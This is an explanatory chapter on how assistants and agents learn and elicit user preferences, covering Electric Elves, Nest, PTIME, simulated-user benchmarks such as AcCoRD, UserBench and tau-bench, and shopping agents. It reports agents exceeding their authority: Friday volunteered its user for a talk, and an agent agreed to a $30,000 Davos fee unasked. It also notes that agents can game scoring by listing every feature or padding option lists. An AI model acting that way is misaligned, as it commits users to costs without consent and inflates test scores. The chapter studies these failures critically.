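In the first version, Friday learned its user's preferences with decision trees, as CAP did. Users didn't want it to make certain decisions alone, so it asked them, but sometimes they were unavailable and everyone else's agents had to wait. The researchers added a time limit, after which Friday followed its learned rules. One Friday then volunteered its user for a presentation he had not agreed to give. It had learned a wrong rule from a few examples, and it applied that rule when he didn't answer its question in time.

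A fixed time-out also caused the mistaken cancellation that Scerri and colleagues described. A do-it threshold could have stopped Friday from volunteering its user, but a threshold alone would have brought back the original problem, because a team can't plan a meeting while one agent waits indefinitely.

The researchers replaced the time limit with the planning method in which an agent weighs the harm of waiting against the risk of a bad decision. In one plan for meetings, Friday asks the user what to do if she hasn't arrived five minutes before the start. If she doesn't answer, it waits until five minutes after the start time, then delays the meeting by 15 minutes to give her more time to answer.

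The researchers also gave Friday's learning a smaller role. The new method covered rescheduling, volunteering a user to present and choosing the presenter. It learned likelihoods, such as how often a user arrives on time, but the researchers left further personalisation for later. Friday could check a prediction about lateness at every meeting, but it rarely learned whether someone was willing to give a talk. It was not allowed to accept invitations, choose restaurants or order meals on its own.

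Electric Elves ran day and night, except during repairs and improvements. Chalupsky and colleagues plotted how many messages the agents exchanged each day over the first seven months, and noticed that group members now sent each other few emails about running late. The system did some useful work, since people had to send those emails before. But message counts don't show how many of the agents' decisions were good, or how often the new method avoided an error that the old one would have made.

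### An exception learned as a routine

The Nest thermostat learned a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures people set. It took about a week to learn its first schedule and kept adapting afterwards. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households. People in ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

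One man was happy with his Nest thermostat when researchers first interviewed him, in February 2012. Later his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, came to visit. The family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest treated the lower setting as a daily preference. By August he was considering uninstalling it. The Nest learned its schedule from times and temperatures alone, and neither showed that someone was visiting, so a better averaging method wouldn't have helped. The traveller's agent would make the same mistake if it booked a quiet family room for every business trip because her son had come to Lisbon.

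Another participant complained that the Nest gave instructions too little weight rather than too much, calling it "arrogant" for changing a temperature that someone had deliberately set for that evening. A single design could satisfy both households by keeping the setting for the evening without adding it to the schedule. An agent has to decide both what to do now and what to learn from a request, and the answers can differ. If a traveller with a recorded preference for aisle seats asks for a window seat today, the agent should book it, but can leave the recorded preference unchanged.

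Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said its learning worked badly. Most participants liked the thermostat anyway, mainly because it looked good and they could control it from a phone, so their overall satisfaction is poor evidence that the learning helped.

Some users changed their own behaviour to improve what the Nest learned. One found his first schedule so erratic that he erased it and then adjusted the temperature at most three times a day. Months later, he deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had learned, and it seemed to stop learning; he didn't know why and assumed it was his fault. Another entered the schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low. These users were trying to teach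 the thermostat, much as people do in models of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but they didn't know what it would infer.

The learning could also work against the energy savings that most people expected when they bought a Nest. They often adjusted the temperature because they were uncomfortable, and the Nest learned those adjustments. Its motion sensor also sometimes failed to detect correctly whether anyone was home. In four of the ten households with diaries, heating or cooling ran while everyone was out. One man was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80 degrees Fahrenheit because the Nest had registered the house as empty.

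Many participants didn't know whether they had saved anything. Those who were confident tended to watch their energy use. One man saw that his air conditioner ran for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the setting by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours. He accepted being a little less comfortable because he had chosen it. Most people lost interest once they had settled on a schedule.

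Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which the system learns from ordinary behaviour but lets the user mark actions it shouldn't learn from. On a booking screen, this could be a box labelled "only for this trip". Marking an exception takes little effort, and the father could have done it for his daughter's visit. But users may not know yet whether a change is temporary. Someone trying a cooler bedroom for the first time wouldn't know whether to mark it.

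An assistant can also propose a change and leave the decision to the user. In a later field study, a system that coached people on their thermostat schedules saved 12.4 percent more energy than automation and 4.7 percent more than manual programming. This suggests that the occupants had information the automated system lacked, and that they still benefited from coaching. The booking agent could similarly ask, before changing its user model, whether the traveller wants quieter rooms on all trips or only when her son is with her.

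### Why usefulness was hard to measure

The Nest was sold as a finished product, so its users generated data every day, an advantage that research prototypes rarely have. PTIME, an assistant for scheduling meetings, was part of CALO, a large project that explored how an office assistant could learn. CALO later led to Apple's Siri. A PTIME user could type a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". Often no time suited everyone, so PTIME looked for compromises, such as choosing a different time or place, leaving out a participant or changing an existing meeting.

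Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, represented the user's trade-offs with a formula called a Choquet integral of order two. It adds a term for each pair of criteria to the usual weighted sum, and can be written as

u = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each x is a score from 0 to 1 on one criterion, and the second sum covers every pair. Suppose the criteria are how well the time suits the user and how many of the invited people can come. She gives each a weight of 0.2, and their pair a weight of 0.6. A schedule that scores 0.9 for time and 0.1 for attendance gets 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.26, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. An additive utility with equal weights would give both schedules 0.5 and miss her preference for the balanced one.

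With six criteria, this model has 21 weights to learn, compared with 63 for a model with a weight for every possible group of criteria. But it assumes that a better score on one criterion never makes a schedule worse. The traveller's preferences between the central hotel and the airport hotel violate that assumption, because the better location depends on when she lands. A designer would have to define a criterion such as "easy to reach on arrival" before the model could represent her preferences.

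PTIME first asked the user for her preferences, then learned from her choices. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, explains that it typically showed ten schedules, including some that differed from its best guesses. When the user picked one, PTIME assumed she preferred it to the others and updated its model. One choice therefore gave it nine comparisons without an extra question. But these comparisons are less reliable if she didn't consider the whole list carefully, because a user who takes the first acceptable schedule hasn't rejected the others.

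The researchers planned from the start to measure whether PTIME improved as it learned, and they did so mostly in a controlled test environment that imitated a period of real use. Such a test can show that the learning component predicts choices better with more data, but not that a busy person would save time or keep using the assistant. Yorke-Smith reports that PTIME's builders later thought the project had given too little attention to usefulness and usability.

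They couldn't easily have tested it in real use instead. PTIME needed data from daily use to learn well, but people have little reason to trust their calendars to an unfinished assistant. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), the team's longer account, describes this difficulty of gathering enough data without a fully working system. The version in Berry, Gervasio and colleagues' *PTIME* (2011) could handle meeting requests by email, reserve rooms and connect to commercial calendars. An office can't use a scheduling assistant without such features, though few of them improve its learning algorithm.

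A time that suits PTIME's user may be bad for the people she invites, so researchers also have to decide whose interests count when they evaluate it. Testing the whole assistant can mislead them about one of its parts. If people abandon it because the calendar connection is slow, its preference learning may look worse than it is. Conversely, the Nest's attractive screen and good phone app could make up for poor learning.

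### Small trials and willing users

The trials differ so much in what they measured that nobody can rank the assistants by success:

| Assistant | Users | Duration | Measure of success | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | One faculty member's calendar at first, later others | About five user-years in total | Match between suggested and entered details | Routines changed with the semester |
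| Maes and Kozierok's scheduling agents | Simulated | Several months' worth of meetings | Confidence in right and wrong predictions | Real people are less consistent |
| Electric Elves | Nine people | Seven months of recorded messages | Continued operation, messages and fewer emails about delays | A bad rule and a fixed time limit |
| PTIME | Mainly controlled tests | A six-year project | Improvement through learning | Too little evidence of usefulness in daily work |
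| Nest | 23 people in 19 households | Mostly one to nine months of use | Interviews and diaries | Temporary changes became part of the schedule |

A small trial can miss serious problems even when it goes perfectly. Suppose nine people use a booking agent and none of them has a serious problem. If the nine were a random sample, the share of all users who would have one could still be as high as 28 percent, because at that rate a group of nine would have no serious problems about 5 percent of the time. Rare failures are even harder to catch. If each of the nine takes four trips a year, the agent books only 36 trips, and a fault that ruins one trip in 100 would have about a 70 percent chance of never appearing in that year.

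Most trial users weren't a random sample either. The people who used Electric Elves worked in the group that built it. They knew what it was supposed to do, could ask a colleague to repair it, and had a professional reason to keep using it when it embarrassed them. They also let an agent follow their movements. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the project, liked the results enough to ask for a version for its own staff. But the office version needed detailed information about everyone's calendar, and the fact that nine researchers were willing to provide it is weak evidence that other employees would.

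Yang and Newman's participants were mostly affluent and interested in new technology, though they hadn't built the Nest. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men and at least nine designed or developed software. This strengthens the finding that participants couldn't work out what the Nest was learning, since people with less technical experience would probably struggle too. However, enthusiasts may adjust a new device more often than most people, which would give it more exceptions to learn by mistake. The study therefore can't show how common the problem is in ordinary homes.

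None of these trials compared people using a learning assistant with similar people using the same assistant without the learning, so the benefits could have come from reminders, a better screen or the researchers' attention. A stronger trial of a booking agent would randomly assign travellers to a version that learns or one that asks the same few questions before each trip. It would then measure how many bookings they changed, how much time they spent and how many choices they still endorsed after travelling. A traveller who takes four trips a year would need two and a half years to provide data on ten trips.

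## Tests of language-model agents with simulated users

Many recent tests of language-model agents use a simulated user, a program that plays a written role and answers the agent's questions, because trials with real people are slow. A simulated traveller, for example, can plan a hundred trips in a day.

### A hidden list and a score

A test of this kind needs a list of preferences that the agent can't see, rules for when the simulated user reveals each one, a set of options to search, and a score. *AcCoRD*, the August 2026 test with the forgetful traveller to New York, uses four kinds of preference. For a hotel in Lisbon, they might look like this:

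| Kind | On the hidden list | When the simulated user reveals it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaid | A quiet room | When the agent asks | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |
| Flexible | A garden | When the agent asks, but she admits she could do without it only if the agent has trouble finding one | 1 if met, otherwise 0.6 |
| Unachievable | A room near the meeting for under $150 | When the agent asks, but she offers to pay $170 only after hearing that nothing costs less | 1 if the room meets the $170 limit, otherwise 0 |
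| Triggered | A pool for her son | Only after the agent mentions a pool | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |

The score for a booking is the average of the scores for the items on the list. Suppose the agent asks about noise and price, then books a quiet $170 room near the meeting, in a hotel with no garden or pool. The booking scores (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.65. If the hotel has a pool, the score rises to 0.9, even though the agent never mentioned one. An agent can therefore score well by luck as well as by asking good questions.

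### Five models as shoppers and travel agents

AcCoRD has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. In the shopping test, the agent searches a simulated store with 1.2 million products on behalf of a user with about five preferences. In the travel test, the agent makes two to four bookings, such as a flight and a hotel, choosing each from about 14 options. The user has about 11 preferences in total. GPT-5.1 plays the user in every run, and a conversation can last at most 20 turns.

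The table gives the results with an ordinary prompt. Scores by type range from 0 to 1 and cover only the runs the agent completed. The last column is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent met every preference.

| Test and model | Unsaid | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered | All met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 17 |
| Shopping: DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 20 |
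| Shopping: GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 16 |
| Shopping: GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 25 |
| Shopping: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 26 |
| Travel: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 4 |
| Travel: DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13 |
| Travel: GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6 |
| Travel: GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6 |
| Travel: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21 |

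Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it met every preference at most 29 percent of the time, in the shopping test with a different prompt. The rate is low partly because the lists are long. An agent that met each of 11 preferences 87 percent of the time, independently, would meet all 11 only about 22 percent of the time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so current agents may do better.

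Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the travel test gives an agent between 0.3 and 0.7 for each one it fails to meet. If this partial credit averages 0.5, Claude's score of 0.93 means that it met about 86 percent of flexible preferences, which is no better than its record on unsaid preferences.

Triggered preferences were the hardest kind for every model in AcCoRD's shopping test but not in its travel test, although the paper says they were hardest in both. The average shopping scenario has only 0.35 triggered preferences, so each model's shopping score for them is based on about 35. In the travel test, three of the five models scored lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, DeepSeek and Claude clearly and GPT-4.1 very slightly. One likely reason is that the travel test includes a trap for each unachievable preference, an option that meets everything on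 the list except the user's fallback, so an agent that never learns the fallback is unlikely to book the right option by luck.

The simulated user also caused some of the failures on triggered preferences. When an agent mentioned the right feature, GPT-5.1 revealed the matching preference only 78 percent of the time in the shopping test and 75 percent in the travel test. Even when the simulated user follows the rule, the task is hard because the agent has to name the exact feature. A shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes might want them once she sees a pair, but the agent can't know which of a shoe's many features to mention. An agent could earn points in the test by listing them all, but this would tire a real shopper.

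The agents asked few questions. GPT-5.1 sent the user an average of two messages in the travel test, which had about 11 preferences to discover. In the shopping test, DeepSeek sent no messages in at least half of the runs it completed, yet it met 71 percent of the unstated preferences. Many of these must be easy to meet without asking, for example when the user's budget is well above the usual price.

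AcCoRD's alternative prompt required the agent to declare before each step whether it was unsure about a preference. If it was, it had to message the user. Otherwise, it had to search or book. The two weakest models at this task kept asking questions until the conversation reached its limit. In the travel test, DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 100 to 57 percent, and Llama's fell from 96 to under 23 percent.

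The other three models' overall scores changed by less than 0.03. With 100 scenarios per test, differences that small could easily be due to chance. AcCoRD concludes that the prompt generally doesn't change what agents do, but Claude asked more questions in the travel test. Its messages rose from 4.5 to 7.5 per scenario, while its score barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.82.

### Hints and lists of guesses

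AcCoRD's travel scenarios are adapted from an earlier test in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The simulated user in that test hints at its preferences instead of stating them. It might say that it has a packed schedule and likes to spend little time in transit, and the agent should infer that the user wants a direct flight. If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, the simulated user offers a hint unprompted.

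The scoring is harsher than AcCoRD's. For each booking, the agent gets 1 for the best-value option that meets all the preferences, 0.8 for another option that meets them all, and 0 for anything else, even an option that misses only one preference.

Qian and colleagues tested 11 models on more than 400 scenarios. When each agent could submit only one option per booking, scores ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.33 for GPT-4o. No agent discovered more than 26 percent of the user's preferences through its own questions. Including hints the user gave unprompted, Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most, at 34 percent, but GPT-4o scored higher after learning 27 percent. GPT-4o also simulated the user in every run, which may have raised its own score. Like AcCoRD's models, these 11 are well behind the current leaders.

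In another version of the test, agents could submit several options per booking, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score more than doubled, to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it learned fell from 27 to 15 percent. Each extra option gave it another chance to guess right. Scoring a short list only by its best item therefore rewards an agent for making the list longer. A fairer score would subtract something for every option the user has to read.

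Longer conversations didn't reliably help either. Qian and colleagues found that agents with more turns often repeated themselves or drifted off topic. The number of preferences per booking made more difference. Scores fell as that number rose, and for the same total number of preferences, scores were higher when the preferences were spread over more bookings. An agent may therefore do better to settle the flight before asking about the hotel, as long as it returns to the flight if the two conflict.

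### Current and outdated preferences

Both of these tests cover a single conversation. Other tests give the agent a long record and check whether it acts on the user's latest preference, as the PersonaMem questions used to evaluate HabitusMem did. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended PersonaMem into PersonaMem-Evo, where a preference can change several times, because earlier tests of this kind, such as HorizonBench, often change a preference only once. For example, a user might enjoy strenuous hikes, avoid them after an injury, and then take up gentle trail walks as she recovers.

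PersonaMem-Evo has 505 questions about ten invented people. For each question, the agent uses a history with a median of 597 messages to pick one of four answers. The wrong answers can include one that was right before the person's preference changed. Xu and colleagues discarded any question that a model could answer from the person's profile alone, or without the history, so that an agent couldn't score well by guessing what a nurse or a retired engineer would probably like.

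The eight models tested, each with the A-Mem memory system, averaged 47 percent accuracy, ranging from 40 percent for GPT-5.5 to 52 percent for Kimi K2.6. Blind guessing would give 25 percent. These models are newer than AcCoRD's, though no longer the latest. GPT-5.5 came last here but first on the same paper's tests of command-line work and programming, so an agent's skill at technical tasks is a poor guide to how well it keeps up with a person.

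Forgetting explains only some of the errors. In one set of runs, the agent correctly answered only 47 percent of questions about how a preference had developed over time, although its memory held all the necessary evidence for 92 percent of them. It must often have failed to retrieve the right entries or drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Agents in HabitusMem made a similar error when they ignored records that correctly marked a preference as retracted.

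Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy called EvoMem. Whenever the agent revises an entry in its memory, EvoMem saves the old version, the new version, and the reason and evidence for the change. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Seven of the eight models improved, while the eighth, GLM-5.1, lost almost three points. Accuracy rose by about five points on questions that depended on a change over time or on several scattered preferences. It fell slightly on questions where two preferences conflicted, since a fuller history doesn't show which one should take priority.

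The paper also reports a stricter measure, the share of preference chains for which the agent answered every question correctly. EvoMem raised that share from 40 to 43 percent. But the 313 chains have only 505 questions, an average of 1.6 each, so the measure is barely stricter than ordinary accuracy and can't show whether an agent would stay reliable through years of changes.

PersonaMem-Evo's multiple-choice format also gives an agent no credit for asking the user a question, which would often be the best response. If the user last mentioned hiking eight months ago and the injury may have healed, a good agent would ask. The test therefore measures how well an agent interprets a record, but not whether it can detect when the record is too old to trust.

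### Simulated and real customers

People may behave quite differently from the programs that simulate them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a test with 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. In the study, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played them in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, and it scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

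Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain this. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, and people in 15 percent. A simulated customer might open with her name, email address, order number and date of purchase, while a real one might say only that she needs help with a return. When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to try a different approach, while people were more likely to complain.

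Better models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a similarity score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored lower than that, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more lifelike, but its overall similarity score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

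The size of the error depends on the task and the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent. They then picked 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never completed in five simulated runs to those it had completed every time. The average success rate on these tasks was 50 percent in simulation, by design, and 45 percent with American participants.

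Those averages are close, but the errors are larger for some groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39 percent of the time on tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation. Part of this difference is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, and would then seem to improve in any new round, whether the users were real or simulated.

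The averages also hide differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 51 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52 percent and 33 percent, although the figure for speakers of African American Vernacular English comes from only 22 people. A test with one simulated customer can't show whether an agent serves some users much worse than others.

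Neither study used AcCoRD or UserBench, and their results don't carry over directly. The τ-bench customers made the agent's work easier by volunteering information, whereas AcCoRD's simulated user withholds each preference until the agent asks for it. AcCoRD may be harder than real life in that respect, since our traveller might well mention that her son is coming when the agent asks about her budget. But she might also stop answering after the third question, which AcCoRD's user never does. Because these errors have opposite effects on an AcCoRD score, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

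The people in both studies were also playing customers described in tasks they were given, so the comparison shows how people talk to an agent when someone else has decided what they want. It can't show what happens when people decide what they want during the conversation.

### What the answer key leaves out

Simulated users don't form preferences during the conversation either. AcCoRD's triggered preferences resemble the constructed preferences in the laboratory experiments, but the wish for a pool is on the hidden list before the conversation starts. The agent may or may not uncover that wish, but it can't change it. If an agent's descriptions of two hotels steered the user towards the more expensive one, AcCoRD would score that as an ordinary mistake. It couldn't detect that a real traveller might have come to want the more expensive hotel.

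The answer key also specifies how the user will compromise. One of AcCoRD's travellers wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 and will accept $200 if that isn't possible, so when the upgrade costs $200, the test gives credit only for buying it. A real traveller told that price might pay it, fly economy, or look for another airline, and might not know which until she had thought about it.

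AcCoRD's score is also an additive utility. It adds up separate, equally weighted scores for the preferences within each booking, then averages over the bookings. The value of a hotel therefore can't depend on the flight, so an agent could earn full marks for a flight and a hotel that make a bad trip together. Flexible preferences make the scoring a little less strict, since an agent that gives up the garden still gets partial credit, but each travel booking still has only one fully right option.

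In the τ-bench study, participants often disagreed with the test's answer key. The test checks automatically whether the agent left the company's database in exactly the expected state. Participants judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, and reviewers have also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and answer keys. But in some cases the agent had probably found a different solution that suited the customer just as well. That should be even more common with trips, where more outcomes are acceptable.

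Using a language model's ratings instead of an answer key creates other errors. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants and gave the agent higher scores for being humanlike and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower scores for completing the task.

### Training agents on simulated users

Because prompting helped so little, AcCoRD recommends training agents to collaborate. Qian and colleagues had set aside 2,651 of UserBench's scenarios for such training. *UserRL* (2025), from the same group, turns UserBench into a training environment called TravelGym, where the agent learns by reinforcement learning, earning points over many conversations with the simulated user.

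What an agent learns depends on how it is scored. If only the final booking counts, an agent can do fairly well by guessing early, as many of UserBench's models did. Qian and colleagues suggest giving the agent some credit for each preference it uncovers, awarding fewer points the later it finds a suitable option, and penalizing a right answer reached without asking enough questions. AcCoRD lists several related methods, including CollabLLM, which rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation and not just the next turn, and PPP, which rewards an agent for finishing the task, taking the initiative and adapting to the individual user.

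A higher score after such training shows that the agent has learned to deal with its simulated user. Some of what it learns should be useful with people, such as asking about luggage before buying a ticket. But it may also learn habits that help only in the test, such as reciting every feature of every hotel or submitting a long list of options. If the simulated customers are always polite and supply their order numbers, the agent gets no practice with irritated customers who leave them out.

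Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports that AgentA/B, a system with a similar use on websites, detected which versions of a page were easier to use. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Developers who use human conversations to improve the simulator should evaluate it on conversations with different people. For a booking agent, those people should be planning trips they intend to take, because a participant with an assigned list of preferences has no reason to change her mind.

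## Agents that buy things: trials, usage records and surveys

A simulated user loses nothing when an agent books the wrong hotel, but two products that reached consumers in late 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, let agents spend real people's money. Both require the user to approve every purchase.

### What the user approves

Meta's Muse agent became available in the United States in September 2026, as an app and inside WhatsApp. It can keep working on a task after the user closes the app. Shivam's *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you* says that Muse waits for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) says that connecting a store, letting Muse read an inbox and authorising a purchase each require a separate permission.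 A user who has connected a store and saved a card still has to approve each order.

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 to adults in the United States who pay for its Pro plan. A purchase takes five steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Her agent finds the items and takes them to the checkout.
3. She sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan.
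4. The card network issues a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one.
5. The merchant accepts or declines the order.

CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) notes that the user's approval doesn't mean the merchant has accepted the order. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that fraud systems may wrongly flag an agent's purchase as suspicious and decline or cancel it. If a shop cancels an order for headphones, the user can buy them elsewhere. But if our traveller's agent buys a non-refundable flight and the hotel then cancels her room, she has to find another room for those dates. The agent would do better to have the hotel confirm a refundable room before paying for the flight.

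The approval screen also shows only the result of the agent's search. The traveller could notice a room in the wrong city or a total above her budget, but she wouldn't see the guesthouse the agent had rejected, or why.

OpenAI plans to let users set limits in advance, which could cover spending, product categories and time periods, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* (2026) reports that the company considers further safeguards necessary before offering this. Visa, which helped build the Wallet, describes similar limits, including an amount above which the agent must ask the user. But it expects most agents to request approval for each purchase at first, according to Fortune (2026).

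### A limit nobody stated

Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a technology start-up in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for a fee of $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The New York Times first reported the case. In CBS News' later account, *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which made the agent, said that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

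On the facts reported, a missing instruction seems at least as likely a cause. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and may not have thought to say how much he would pay, because conference speakers often pay nothing. The agent would have had to notice that a fee of this size changed the request. However likely it thought he was to want the slot, the possible loss was large enough that it clearly should have asked him.

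A spending limit would help in such a case only if it covered promises as well as payments. An agent that agrees to a fee by email may commit its user before any card is involved, so an approval screen at the checkout would come too late. Muse asks before it sends an email, which protects the user better if the user reads the email.

Lee told CBS News that agents can do ordinary shopping but are hard to trust, and that his company doesn't recommend using them for it yet. One case can't show how often agents overspend, but it is a good test for any proposed safeguard because Heyneman's agent did what he had asked.

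### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026 Visa published a test of how well agents discover such unstated requirements. Twenty-two models from 12 developers each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 attempts. The tasks included choosing a television, a laptop and a personal care appliance.

In one task, a customer who wants a television mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership he holds with a supplier. The agent has to find out his budget, the video formats he needs for family films, and what he wants for gaming. To pass, it must uncover every requirement on the task's list and then make the right decision, which is to buy nothing if no product fits.

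The models failed 42.8 percent of attempts, or about 424. In 54 percent of those failures, about 229 attempts, the agent still bought something. Visa's figure includes both purchases of the wrong product and purchases made before the agent had uncovered all the requirements, some of which may have been suitable by luck. Visa's announcement doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, so at most 23 percent of attempts ended with a product the customer wouldn't want. News reports, such as *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* on the Swedish business site Realtid, often describe all of these as purchases of the wrong product.

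Visa's scoring is stricter about lucky guesses than *AcCoRD*'s, which gives an agent credit for a pool it never asked about. A lucky guess serves the customer just as well that time, but gives her little reason to trust the agent with the next purchase.

The best models passed 82.2 percent of their attempts (37 of 45), and the worst passed 28.9 percent (13 of 45). The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the five that uncovered the fewest. This gap is weaker evidence for asking questions than it looks, because uncovering the requirements is part of the definition of passing. The five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for the five cheapest.

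The models were inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the successful attempts therefore came from a model that failed the same task on another try. So a user who sees an agent choose one television well can infer less than she might think about how it would choose the next.

Visa hasn't yet tested checkout or payment, and its examples are single products, whose features probably interact less than a flight and a hotel do. Visa also sells services meant to make agents' purchases more trustworthy, so it gains if people conclude that agents need them. The figures released in Taiwan differed slightly, with 56.6 percent of attempts passed instead of 57.2, according to udn's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*.

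### How agents choose between similar options

Even an agent that knows everything its user wants may find several products that fit, and its choice among them can depend on features of the page that the user doesn't care about. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents favoured the top row of the page, which the products themselves can't explain because their positions were random. Different models preferred different columns. The agents also tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to pick those that the store endorsed.

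The order of offers also affects which one an agent chooses. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, the customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, even when better ones followed. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

These effects should be strongest when no option is clearly best. In the noisy-choice model, suppose β is 1 and the top place on the list adds 1 point to a hotel's utility. If the guesthouse and the modern hotel are equally good for the traveller, the agent books whichever is on top 73 percent of the time. If the hotel lower on the list is better by 5 points, the agent still books it 98 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but any fixed bonus for position behaves this way.

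If an agent chooses between two acceptable hotels by their position in a list, it does little harm to a single traveller. The effect is larger when thousands of travellers use the same model, since the hotel at the top would then get most of the bookings without being any better, and the booking site could sell the top position. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review early evidence that agents' demand can concentrate on a few products and that a model update can substantially shift market shares. After an update, an agent might choose a different hotel even though the traveller's own taste has not changed.

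Reusens and colleagues also cite research in which language models were more easily nudged than people, and other work in which models had trouble following uncommon preferences. If both findings hold for booking agents, a traveller with unusual tastes has the most to lose, because her agent may lean towards the popular option and also be influenced by the seller's layout.

A designer can easily test whether list position affects the agent's choice by shuffling the list and having the agent choose again. If it picks the same hotel each time, position probably didn't determine the choice. If its choice changes with the order, the agent rates the options about equally, which is a good reason for it to show the user a short list.

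### What people do with shopping agents

So far agents make very few purchases. Realtid reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that they account for 0.4 percent of global e-commerce transactions. Muse has more than 10 million users, according to Financial Express, but DoorDash and Uber say they have received relatively few orders from agents. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout, which let people buy certain products inside ChatGPT, saw little adoption and closed in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* attributes the failure partly to a 4 percent fee that retailers disliked, so the failure doesn't show that shoppers rejected the idea.

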